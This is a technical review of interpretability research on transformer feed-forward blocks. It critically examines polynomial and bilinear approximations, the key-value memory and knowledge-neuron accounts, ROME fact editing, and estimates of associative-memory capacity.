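A quadratic term captures almost nine tenths of what the linear term misses at $b=0$, but little more than a quarter at $b=-2$. The quadratic term helps less at $b=-2$ because a parabola that rises steeply on the right also rises on the left, where the neuron is inactive. Describing a neuron that is active less often takes a higher-degree polynomial.

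Rarely active neurons also add little variance to the remainder. If their output vectors have equal length, the neuron with $b=0$ adds about 18 times as much as the one with $b=-2$. So one might expect the remainder of a typical block to be mostly quadratic.

But neurons that are each mostly linear or quadratic can sum to a function that is mostly of higher degree, so measuring them individually isn't enough to characterize a whole block. For example, $\max(0,x+1) - 2\max(0,x) + \max(0,x-1)$ is a triangular bump around zero. Its three neurons are active on 84%, 50% and 16% of inputs, and at least 80% of the variance of each is linear or quadratic. The bump has no linear part, and 58% of its variance lies above degree two.

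### Sixteen products and 3,072 neurons

To test for products in real blocks, Whipp froze the best linear map and trained a small bilinear term beside it. The parameter counts fit a sum of sixteen products, each with two input vectors and one output vector:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{16}(a_k\cdot x)(c_k\cdot x)\,p_k.$$

The linear part is fixed, so any rise in held-out $R^2$ comes from the products. Over the 36 blocks of GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, the median gain was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. The correlation between the gain and the size of the remainder was only 0.004. In llama-160m, for example, block 4 has a larger remainder than block 1 (0.61 versus 0.53) but gained less (0.004 versus 0.078). Whipp concludes that the remainder is not "low-order multiplicative" and must be of higher order or distributed over many terms.

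In a few blocks, the gain is larger than this summary suggests. It is largest in block 2 of Pythia-160m, where sixteen products account for more than a third of the remainder, a large share for so few products. In block 1 of llama-160m, the share is about 15%.

The small gains in the other blocks are hard to interpret, because sixteen products would recover little even from a purely quadratic remainder if enough neurons contributed to it. For example, in an untrained GELU block of GPT-2's size, with the random weights assumed earlier, about 81% of the output variance is linear, and the quadratic part makes up about 98% of the remainder. This part is a sum of 3,072 unrelated squares, one per neuron. Sixteen products could reproduce roughly sixteen of them, or 0.5%, raising $R^2$ by about 0.001. By Whipp's criterion, this remainder would also count as not multiplicative.

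Whipp also trained a GELU network with 768 hidden neurons, a quarter of the original width, on two blocks each of GPT-2 and llama-160m. The last two columns are calculated from the reported scores.

| Block | $R^2$, linear map | $R^2$, with sixteen products | $R^2$, GELU network | Share of remainder, products | Share of remainder, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.960 | 4% | 13% |
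| GPT-2, block 10 | 0.736 | 0.746 | 0.768 | 4% | 12% |
| llama-160m, block 1 | 0.402 | 0.475 | 0.483 | 12% | 14% |
| llama-160m, block 10 | 0.527 | 0.539 | 0.585 | 3% | 12% |

GPT-2's original block is a GELU network, so the GELU network is the right kind of function to approximate it. It still recovers only about an eighth of the remainder, because it has too few neurons, some of which it needs to reproduce the linear part, or because its training did not find the best solution. A much smaller bilinear term could fail for the same reasons, so its failure is weak evidence that products are the wrong kind of function.

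Adding product terms to both layers of the GELU network improved $R^2$ by at most 0.003. Whipp infers that an extra hidden layer helps and multiplication doesn't, but in llama-160m's block 1, the GELU network may have gained nothing from explicit products because it was already computing them. Four GELU neurons can approximate the product $x_1x_2$, because it equals $\big((x_1+x_2)^2 - (x_1-x_2)^2\big)/4$ and $\text{GELU}(z) + \text{GELU}(-z)$ is close to $0.8z^2$ for small $z$.

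Whipp acknowledges that a higher rank might recover more, but proposes trying products of three or more features next. It would be more informative to first increase the number of pairwise products from 16 to 64, 256 and 1,024. If the gain kept growing, the remainder would consist of many pairwise products. If it levelled off well below the full remainder, products of three or more features would be the more likely explanation. The larger fits would need far more than the roughly 12,000 tokens the survey used for each block.

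### Polynomials up to degree seven

In the smallest GPT-2, Balogh fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the remainder by ridge regression, using the 10% of tokens with the longest remainders and reducing each input to its 50 leading principal components (the directions in which inputs vary most). On held-out tokens, no polynomial explained more than 6% of the remainder's variance at layer 9 or 26% at layer 11. At layer 9, raising the degree made the predictions worse.

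To test whether different groups of tokens need different polynomials, Balogh clustered the tokens of layer 9 by five methods and fitted a polynomial to each cluster. The best cluster reached an $R^2$ of 0.02, and the average was negative for every method. The only success was a cubic fitted to the paragraph break at layer 11, which reached 0.45. Balogh concludes that the remainder has no smooth structure and that the block makes binary decisions instead.

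The polynomials may have lacked cross terms (products of different components) that they needed. Balogh doesn't say whether the fits included them, but the sensitivity checks suggest that they didn't. At the default penalty, the cubic's score at layer 9 stayed between 0.038 and 0.043 as the number of components rose from 10 to 100. With cross terms, the number of coefficients per output would have risen from 286 to 176,851, and the score should have changed noticeably. A cubic in 50 variables with all cross terms has 23,426 coefficients per output, and a polynomial of degree seven has 264 million, while about 7,000 of the sample's 100,000 tokens were available for fitting.

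Keeping only 50 components also limits how much the fit can predict, especially at higher degrees. The components hold over 95% of the input variance, but a neuron may respond mainly to directions outside them. For Gaussian inputs, if the components account for a share $\kappa$ of the variance of a neuron's pre-activation, even a perfect fit can predict only a share $\kappa^k$ of the variance in the degree-$k$ part of the neuron's output. With $\kappa = 0.5$, that is a quarter for the quadratic part and an eighth for the cubic part. Salfati's projections of the residual stream showed that low-variance directions matter to GPT-2. The sensitivity checks stopped at 100 of 768 components, so they can't rule out this effect.

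The negative scores for clusters may come from having too few tokens. If the 7,000 tokens split into five equal clusters and each polynomial is a cubic without cross terms (151 coefficients), Mourtada's formula gives a score of about −0.12 when there is no pattern to find, before accounting for any improvement from the ridge penalty. The measured scores averaged between −0.02 and −0.07 for four of the five methods. Balogh found that finer clusters of function words improved the fit to the training tokens but left the held-out score negative, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

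The score of 0.26 at layer 11 is also hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no smooth structure, especially since it comes from a restricted polynomial fitted to the most nonlinear tokens. Switching does not by itself imply a high polynomial degree either. Neuron 2123, the supposed exception handler in that layer, is active on 11% of tokens. A ReLU neuron with that activation rate and a normally distributed input would have about 70% of its variance in the linear and quadratic terms.

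### Computing the quadratic part from the weights

For Gaussian inputs one can write down the entire quadratic part of a block without searching for products. The best linear map is the average of the first derivatives, and the quadratic part depends in the same way on the second derivatives. With $z_i = w_i\cdot x + b_i$ for the pre-activation of neuron $i$, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance of the inputs, it is

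$$\frac12\sum_i \mathbb{E}[\sigma''(z_i)]\,\Big(\big(w_i\cdot(x-\mu)\big)^2 - w_i^\top\Sigma w_i\Big)\,v_i.$$

Each neuron contributes one squared term. For ReLU, the factor $\mathbb{E}[\sigma''(z_i)]$ is the probability density of the pre-activation at zero, so neurons whose pre-activations are often near zero are weighted most heavily.

Belrose and Rigg's formulas extend to polynomials of any degree. In their network for handwritten digits, a quadratic function explained over 95% of the output variance at the end of training. The share explained by a quadratic function stayed nearly constant while the share explained by a linear one fell, so what the network learned during that phase was largely quadratic.

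Belrose and Rigg's quadratic function was far more flexible than Whipp's because it could use all 307,720 squares and pairwise products of the 784 pixels. Solving for so many coefficients exactly was not feasible for a mixture of ten Gaussians, so they computed a solution for standard normal inputs and then improved it by gradient descent. The 95% applies to samples from the mixture, which imitates the digits, and to a network with a single hidden layer and ten outputs. They did not convert a transformer block, though they suggest doing so.

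Their approach would allow a better test of the blocks in Whipp's survey. One could compute the quadratic part above from each block's weights, add it to the linear map with one fitted scaling factor, and score the sum on held-out tokens. This would include a squared term for each of the 3,072 neurons without learning their directions from a small sample. Real inputs aren't Gaussian, so a low score would still be ambiguous, but a high one would show directly that the remainder is mostly quadratic.

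### Reading a bilinear layer

Another way to get a quadratic block is to train one. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study bilinear layers, whose hidden values are the products $(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)$. If $P_{ka}$ is the weight from hidden neuron $a$ to output $k$, that output is

$$y_k = \sum_a P_{ka}\,(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x) = x^\top Q_k\,x,\qquad Q_k = \frac12\sum_a P_{ka}\,(w_av_a^\top + v_aw_a^\top).$$

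Each output is therefore one quadratic form. The entry of $Q_k$ in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how strongly input coordinates $i$ and $j$ act together on output $k$. The same formula works for any direction in the output, not just single coordinates.

Since $Q_k$ is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_1, e_2, \dots$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, and

$$y_k = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2.$$

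An eigenvector with a large positive eigenvalue is an input pattern that raises the output, and one with a large negative eigenvalue lowers it. The sign of the eigenvector has no meaning, because the formula squares its dot product with the input.

For example, the product $x_1x_2$ has eigenvalues 1/2 and −1/2, with eigenvectors along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. If only $x_1$ is active, the input matches both eigenvectors equally and their contributions cancel. If both inputs are active and have the same sign, the positive contribution is larger. So a pair of eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign indicates that the layer responds to two features being active together.

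Pearce and colleagues found such a pair in a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in a block's inputs and outputs. One output feature is active on negations and promotes words such as "good" and "safe". Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Features for negation and negative sentiment have little effect on this output feature separately but a strong effect together, as in "not bad". The two eigenvectors alone predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66. Pearce and colleagues say they chose this example because it was clear.

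Across three language models, two eigenvectors were enough to predict most output features with a correlation above 0.75. This correlation was measured only on tokens where the feature is active, and a correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained. The result also depends on how long the autoencoder is trained. For one block, training sixteen times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error hardly changed.

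### Why trained bilinear layers are enough

Models trained with bilinear layers perform about as well as those with activation functions. In Shazeer's comparison, bilinear layers beat ReLU and GELU in pretraining and came close to SwiGLU. After fine-tuning, the bilinear model averaged 73.8 on SuperGLUE, compared with 73.0 for GELU and 74.6 for SwiGLU. In Pearce and colleagues' story model, the bilinear version's loss was higher than the SwiGLU version's by 0.016 after the same number of passes through the data, and by 0.001 after the same training time.

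These results are compatible with the failure of Whipp's bilinear term, because a block can be simple for each feature and still need thousands of products in total. Shazeer's trained layers have 2,048 hidden neurons, each computing one product, while Whipp's term has only sixteen products. Two eigenvectors with eigenvalues of opposite sign amount to exactly one product, because $\alpha^2-\beta^2 = (\alpha+\beta)(\alpha-\beta)$. So even if two such eigenvectors described each output feature perfectly, sixteen products could cover only about sixteen features, and the autoencoders for the story model have 2,048.

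Whipp's term also had to reproduce the particular function that a GELU or SwiGLU block had learned, with every other weight in the model fixed, whereas a model trained with bilinear layers only has to predict text well and can use different functions in each block to do so. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) says that bilinear layers "impose" a multilinear structure on the model. Their success is therefore no evidence that ordinary training produces the same structure.

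Depth helps too, because a quadratic function of a quadratic function has degree four. Twelve successive bilinear blocks can reach degree 4,096, even without counting attention and normalisation. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) studied this on a task where the model must infer a polynomial from examples in its prompt. A ten-layer transformer with ordinary bilinear layers did much better on higher-degree polynomials than one whose bilinear weights had a sparse pattern that prevents this stacking. A model can therefore build a sharp threshold gradually over several bilinear layers, whereas a quadratic replacement for one GELU block has to approximate that block's thresholds in a single step.

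*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes models that also replace attention with polynomials, and cites earlier work for the claim that they perform comparably to standard transformers. Such models would be useful for calibrating Whipp's test, because the remainder of a trained bilinear block is exactly quadratic in its normalised input. If sixteen products recovered as little of that remainder as they do in GPT-2, a low gain would not be evidence against a quadratic remainder.

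### Does gating make the remainder quadratic?

A SwiGLU neuron computes $\text{SiLU}(g)\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are projections of its input. If $g$ and $u$ are independent and standard normal, multiplying by $u$ raises the degree of each Hermite term of SiLU by one, and the neuron's variance is 12% linear, 70% quadratic and 17% cubic. About 80% of the remainder is therefore quadratic, and most of the rest is cubic.

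Gating gives a mostly quadratic remainder when gates are open about half the time, but not when they rarely open. With SiLU replaced by a ReLU gate that is open on 2.3% of inputs, $\max(0, g-2)\,u$, only 9% of the variance is quadratic and 90% is of higher degree. Neurons can also combine, as in the triangular bump, so the remainder of a whole block may differ from that of a single neuron.

Whipp found that the remainders of llama-160m's gated blocks were no easier to recover with products than those of GELU blocks, and that in TinyLlama the products added at most 0.001 to $R^2$. But each gated block is a sum of thousands of gated products (3,072 in llama-160m and 5,632 in TinyLlama), so sixteen products are again too few to settle the question.

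An experiment by Pearce and colleagues gives better evidence of how much TinyLlama depends on its activation function. They used the general form of Swish, $z\cdot\text{sigmoid}(\beta z)$, which is SiLU at $\beta=1$ and the linear function $z/2$ at $\beta=0$. They lowered $\beta$ steadily from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of fine-tuning on web text, which made the gated blocks purely bilinear, and then trained for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 nats higher, or 5% in perplexity, than that of a copy trained the same way with its activation function intact, and the gap was still shrinking. The conversion used about 0.013% as many tokens as TinyLlama's original training.

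A model whose blocks fit a linear map very poorly can do almost as well with blocks whose only nonlinearity is multiplication. This doesn't show that the original blocks were nearly quadratic, because the 400 million tokens of training during conversion may have changed what they compute. Belrose and Rigg's formulas could be used to estimate the quadratic share of each block in the original TinyLlama. A high share would mean that the conversion had little to change, while a low share would mean that the model learned a different computation that works almost as well.

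## The case for treating feed-forward blocks as key-value memories

Researchers have not yet found a short description of the nonlinear remainder of a trained block. This is to be expected if the block is a memory of many separate patterns, as Geva and colleagues propose. Later work extended their account to facts.

Calling a feed-forward block a memory can mean at least three things: that its formula can be written as a lookup with keys and values, that single hidden neurons respond to patterns a person would recognise, or that particular neurons hold particular facts, such as the capital of Ireland, and the model retrieves the facts from there. The lookup formula is beyond dispute, and the recognisable patterns have reasonable support, but the evidence that particular neurons hold particular facts is weak.

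### The block written as a lookup

The memory that Geva and colleagues use for comparison has a list of keys $k_i$ and a list of values $v_i$. Given an input $x$, it returns

$$\text{MN}(x) = \sum_i p_i\,v_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(x\cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(x\cdot k_j)}.$$

Leaving out constants, a standard feed-forward block computes

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i,$$

with neuron $i$'s input weights as the key and its output weights as the value.

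| Step | Softmax memory | Feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the input with each key | $x\cdot k_i$ | $x\cdot k_i$ |
| Turn the match into a coefficient | $p_i$, always positive; all coefficients add up to 1 | $\sigma(x\cdot k_i)$; with ReLU it can be zero, and the sum is not fixed |
| Combine the values | Weighted average | Weighted sum |

A softmax memory and a ReLU feed-forward block differ only in how they turn key scores into coefficients, but this difference matters for the idea of retrieval. Suppose three keys match an input with scores of 5, 1 and 0. The softmax coefficients are 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007, so the memory returns almost exactly the first value. The ReLU block returns $5v_1 + v_2$. If the second score also rises to 5, the first softmax coefficient falls to about a half, because the coefficients must sum to 1. The ReLU block still adds $5v_1$ and now adds $5v_2$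 too, because each coefficient depends only on its own key's score.

Any two-layer network can be written this way, including an untrained one with random weights and the small network that computes modular addition with sines and cosines. The notation is useful, but it is not evidence that a block has memorised anything.

The key-value notation fits gated blocks less well. In these blocks, each value vector has two input vectors instead of one key, and its coefficient can be strongly negative, so the same neuron can add its value vector on some tokens and subtract it on others.

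### What single neurons respond to

To find out whether keys match readable patterns, Geva and colleagues studied a model with 16 layers and 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103. They picked 10 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer at random, 160 in all, and collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated each neuron most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of each neuron's 25.

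Annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron they examined, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fit at least one pattern. For example, one neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television programmes. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, often just a shared last word. From layer 10 on, the examples more often shared a topic or meaning. Consistent with this, deleting the last word of an example changed a neuron's activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

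But the 25 strongest examples are a poor guide to a neuron's ordinary behaviour. In this model, a typical input activates at least 10% of the neurons. The training text has over 100 million tokens, so a neuron with an average rate of 10% is active about ten million times, and the students saw only the 25 strongest of those cases. The criterion was also lenient, since a pattern had to appear in only three of the 25 examples, and Geva and colleagues did not run the same test on an untrained model.

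Silencing neurons gives better evidence because it tests what they do for the model. *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (Haider, Farooq and colleagues, 2024) studied two 2.7-billion-parameter models trained on code. The patterns again went from keywords in early layers to constructs such as iterators in later ones. The researchers then silenced the neurons whose 50 strongest examples included a chosen topic, such as the Python library numpy. Accuracy fell noticeably on that topic but hardly at all elsewhere.

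The same approach works for speech. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, looked for neurons specific to female or male voices in a model fine-tuned to identify speakers, and set their value vectors to zero. Erasing the "female" values raised the error rate by 18.6 points for women and 4.1 for men. Erasing the "male" values raised it by 2.2 points for women and 22.4 for men. In both studies the researchers silenced whole groups of neurons, so the results are evidence that neurons specialise to some degree, but not that each neuron has one readable meaning.

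### From values to next words

If a key matches a pattern, its value should favour the words that tend to follow that pattern. Geva and colleagues tested this by multiplying each value vector by the model's output embedding matrix to get a score for each of the roughly 270,000 tokens in the vocabulary. They then compared the top-scoring token with the token that actually followed the example that activated the neuron most strongly.

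In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never agreed, but from layer 11 the agreement rate rose quickly, to 3.5%. Geva and colleagues compare this with 0.0004% for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, but that baseline is too low. The next token is often a common one ("the" alone makes up about one word in twenty of English text), so values that gave common words high scores would agree fairly often by chance. Pairing each key with the value of another neuron in the same layer would be a fairer baseline.

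Some neurons fit the description closely. Among the 100 values with the most confident predictions, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the predicted token followed at least one of the key's 50 strongest examples. One value in layer 15 favours "part", and that word followed 92% of its key's examples, as in "owing in large part". But even in the upper layers, over 96% of neurons failed the basic test. Their values may work through later layers instead of directly favouring a word, and this method would not detect that.

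Geva and colleagues also examined whether a block's output comes from single entries. They took 4,000 sentence beginnings that the model had not trained on and found the top-scoring token for each block's whole output. In every layer, this token was not the top token of any of the 4,096 values for at least 68% of the examples. This can easily happen when values are added together. If one value gives three words scores of 3, 2 and 0, and another gives them 0, 2 and 3, the second word has the highest total, 4, although neither value ranks it first.

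When the block's prediction matched that of at least one value, the predicted token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the input had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may "cache" very common patterns. For most inputs, though, the block combines hundreds of values into a prediction that none of them makes alone, and this is hard to describe as retrieving a record.

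### Neurons compared with learned features

Many researchers have stopped looking for meaning in single neurons and train sparse autoencoders instead. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the extra training is worthwhile. They scored a block's own neurons, sparse autoencoders and transcoders on the same benchmark. A transcoder is a wide network trained to imitate the block with few neurons active at a time. The table shows results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a gated model from Google.

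| Score | Block's neurons | Ten strongest neurons per token | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Neurons with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Concept detection | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Splitting of simple concepts (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Removing an unwanted concept | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
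| Share of output variance kept | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

For the readability score, a language model summarises the texts that activate a feature and uses the summary to predict where else the feature is active. Concept detection measures how well a few features predict a property such as sentiment in new text. The row on unwanted concepts reports whether switching off a few features stops a classifier of professions from using a concept such as gender.

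Ye and colleagues conclude that the block's neurons are about as interpretable as the learned features. Their scores on readability and concept detection are close, but neurons with random weights also score close to both. On readability, the trained neurons score only 0.03 higher than the random ones, and the sparse autoencoder scores 0.10 higher. In Llama-3.1-8B the margins are 0.10 and 0.16. The reported uncertainty of each readability score is about ±0.25, so the benchmark can't establish that the methods are equal. The sparse autoencoder is clearly better at removing unwanted concepts, though Ye and colleagues found that score unstable.

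One author also judged 50 features of each kind without knowing their origin, using ten example texts per feature. The interpretable features included 14 of the block's neurons, 15 of the sparse autoencoder's features and 27 of the transcoder's. With samples of 50, the transcoder's lead is unlikely to be chance. In the earlier study, every neuron had a pattern, but part of that difference must come from the looser criterion, which required a pattern in only three of 25 examples.

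If single neurons were the block's natural units, a transcoder trained on the block should recover many of them. Ye and colleagues compared the output vectors of the block's 9,216 neurons with those of 16,384 transcoder features. Only 527 neurons matched a feature with a cosine above 0.9, and 41% had no match above 0.3. These neurons may combine several simpler features that the transcoder separates, or the transcoder may have learned features that the block does not use. Ye and colleagues say they cannot tell from their analysis which explanation is right.

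### How many entries a token uses

A lookup normally uses few entries, so sparse activity would favour the memory account. In *Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2023) counted active neurons in a ReLU model with 47 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103. On average, fewer than 200 of the 2,053 neurons in each block (under 10%) were active. They also cite a count in which 10% of the neurons in a block accounted for 90% of the total activation. Geva and colleagues found considerably less sparsity in a larger model trained on the same text, with 10% to 50% of neurons active.

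Counting zeros doesn't work for gated blocks, because SiLU and GELU are almost never exactly zero. The last row of the table above instead shows how much of the variance of a block's output is preserved when only the ten strongest neurons are kept at each token. Ten neurons preserve 16% in Gemma-2-2B, where they are about 0.1% of the block's 9,216, and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. Activity is thus far from even, but the other neurons together still account for most of the output.

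Sparse activity fits other accounts too, since a network that computes different functions for different cases would also activate only some of its neurons at a time.

### Facts in particular neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went beyond patterns and tried to find the neurons that express individual facts. They gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", using 27,738 facts with several differently worded prompts for each. For every hidden neuron they computed an attribution score,

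$$\text{Attr} = \bar h\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar h)}{\partial h}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\bar h$ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt and $P(h)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is $h$. They kept neurons with a score of at least 20% of the maximum for the prompt, and then only those that most of the prompts for the fact had in common.

This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Dai and colleagues adjusted the threshold until that average lay between two and five, so the overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts about different relations.

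Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The drop from zeroing is largely built into the method. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral above equals $P(\bar h) - P(0)$, which is exactly the probability lost when that one neuron is set to zero. Dai and colleagues therefore selected the neurons whose individual removal lowers the probability most, so a drop was expected when they removed them together. It is more surprising that the probability fell by only 29%, since these were the most important few of BERT's 36,864 hidden neurons.

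A test on new text avoids this circularity. Dai and colleagues collected web pages that mention both the subject and the answer, and hid the answer. The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these pages, compared with 0.019 on pages that mention only the subject, where they hid random words instead. A neuron that responds whenever a city's name is missing would therefore pass this test without storing any fact about Ireland. Prompts about the capitals of other countries would be a better comparison.

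They also tried to rewrite facts by subtracting the old answer's word embedding from the knowledge neurons' value vectors and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in none when they edited randomly chosen neurons instead. Random neurons are an easy baseline to beat, though, because many are probably inactive on the prompt, and changing an inactive neuron's value vector has no effect.

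In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the plural determiners "these" and "those" and another for the singular "this" and "that". These neurons were about as localised as those for facts, and in the same upper layers. Silencing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which tends to occur with plural nouns but doesn't require them ("scattered rioting" is correct English). Silencing these neurons reversed the model's choice between a correct and an incorrect form in at most 5.2% of sentences.

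Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. This is a serious objection to knowledge neurons as a theory of facts, because the method for finding those neurons also finds equally convincing ones for something that is not a fact. It is a much weaker objection to the original account of Geva and colleagues, who claimed that neurons match patterns in text and promote likely next words. A neuron that responds to plural contexts and promotes plural words fits that account well.

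An effect can also look specific because it is weak. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) compares methods for finding knowledge neurons in a model that handles images and text. The method whose neurons had the least effect on other knowledge was also less effective at suppressing the knowledge it targeted. Evaluations therefore need to report the effects on both targeted and other knowledge.

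### Editing a fact without finding it

A second line of work treats one matrix of the block, rather than single neurons, as the memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced causal tracing, a way to locate facts, and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a way to change them.

Causal tracing starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model correctly completes with "Seattle". The experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops sharply. The experimenter then restores the original vectors at one token and a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. On average, restoration has the largest effect in the feed-forward blocks of early to middle layers.

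To change the fact, ROME edits $W_{\text{out}}$ in one block. Write $h_*$ for the vector of hidden activations at the last token of the subject. Gradient descent finds an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and the edit is

$$W_{\text{out}}' = W_{\text{out}} + (v_* - W_{\text{out}}h_*)\,a^\top, \qquad a\cdot h_* = 1.$$

Multiplying out gives $W_{\text{out}}'h_* = v_*$, as intended. For any other hidden vector $h$, the output changes by $(a\cdot h)(v_* - W_{\text{out}}h_*)$, so $a$ should be nearly perpendicular to the hidden vectors of other text. ROME uses statistics from a large text sample to choose such an $a$. Ordinary fine-tuning of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J also inserted the new facts, but the fine-tuned model gave wrong answers on nearly 90% of prompts about similar subjects.

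In ROME, a key is the whole hidden vector, the activity of all the block's neurons together, whereas in Geva and colleagues' account it is the input weight vector of one neuron. If ROME's success is evidence for a memory, that memory is spread over many neurons, so the result does not support the idea that four neurons hold a fact.

ROME also does not require a feed-forward block. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) points out that one can treat any linear map as an associative memory, and applies ROME to several linear maps inside Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

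*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* presents successful edits near the traced layers as confirmation that the facts are stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on each of 652 facts that GPT-J gets right. Causal tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range usually edited, but edits within that range still changed them. At layer 6, the layer usually edited, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

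Those percentages exaggerate the finding. Edits reached 96% or more of the maximum possible change at every tested layer except the last. That layer probably accounts for most of the variance, and there was little variation among the others for tracing to predict. But the argument from editing is still weak, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there beforehand.

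A defender of the memory account can reply that ROME adds a new entry instead of finding and replacing the old one. Because every block adds to the residual stream, a strong new entry in one layer can outweigh an old one elsewhere. That reply is plausible, and it means that editing experiments can neither confirm nor refute a claim about where a fact was stored. Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, including erasing facts. Tracing was most useful for predicting an edit's success when the task was to restore the correct answer despite a noised subject, which closely resembles tracing itself. Even then, the choice of layer was a much better predictor.

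Niu and colleagues add that ROME changes wording more than knowledge. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", the model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". A key-value memory should fail in this way, although Niu and colleagues count these failures against the key-value account. A table that lists capitals by country has no entry under "Rome", and changing the entry for one phrase does not change the entry for its synonym. The failures are still good evidence that the edited matrix does not hold knowledge in any rich sense.

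### How much a block could store

For the memory account to be plausible, a block must have room for enough entries. The simplest case is a linear associative memory, a single matrix $W = \sum_i v_ik_i^\top$. If the keys are perpendicular and of length 1, then $Wk_j = v_j$ exactly, but a $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ perpendicular directions. No linear map can exactly recall arbitrary values for more than $d$ keys, even if the keys aren't perpendicular, because at least one key would be a linear combination of the others and the map would have to return the same combination of their values.

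However, a language model only needs to score the right token higher than all the others, which is a weaker requirement than exact recall. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that under this requirement, a linear memory with random keys and values can store a number of associations proportional to $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

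To see why, take $N$ random keys and values of length 1. Then

$$Wk_j = v_j + \sum_{i\ne j}(k_i\cdot k_j)\,v_i.$$

The right value scores about 1. The other terms add noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt N/d$ to each token's score. With $d = 768$ and 8,000 associations, this is 0.12. The highest of 8,000 wrong scores is typically about 0.45, so the right value scores highest nearly every time, even though there are ten times as many associations as dimensions.

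The theorem assumes that every key has a different answer. Real facts often share answers; for example, millions of people have the same country of birth. In the simple sum above, $n$ facts with the same answer add noise of about $\sqrt{n/d}$ to that answer's score, so at $n = d$ the noise is as large as the correct signal. Nichani and colleagues note that without the assumption, the capacity of a linear memory can be as low as about $d$.

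An activation function can reduce interference from keys that don't match the input. Nichani and colleagues construct a two-layer block whose output is approximately $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot x)^q$ for a whole number $q$. In 768 dimensions, two random keys have a dot product of about 0.036. With $q = 3$ this shrinks to about 0.00005, while the matching key still contributes 1. A block with $m$ neurons can then store a number of associations proportional to $md$, again up to logarithmic factors. When they trained small memories to at least 99% accuracy, the results followed both predictions.

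At the usual width of $m = 4d$, the nonlinear block's capacity is proportional to $4d^2$ and the linear memory's to $d^2$. For facts with distinct answers, the activation function therefore increases capacity by at most a constant factor, ignoring logarithms, and the block has eight times as many weights as the linear memory's matrix. A block with a high $R^2_{\text{lin}}$ could still be a memory, because its linear part could hold thousands of associations.

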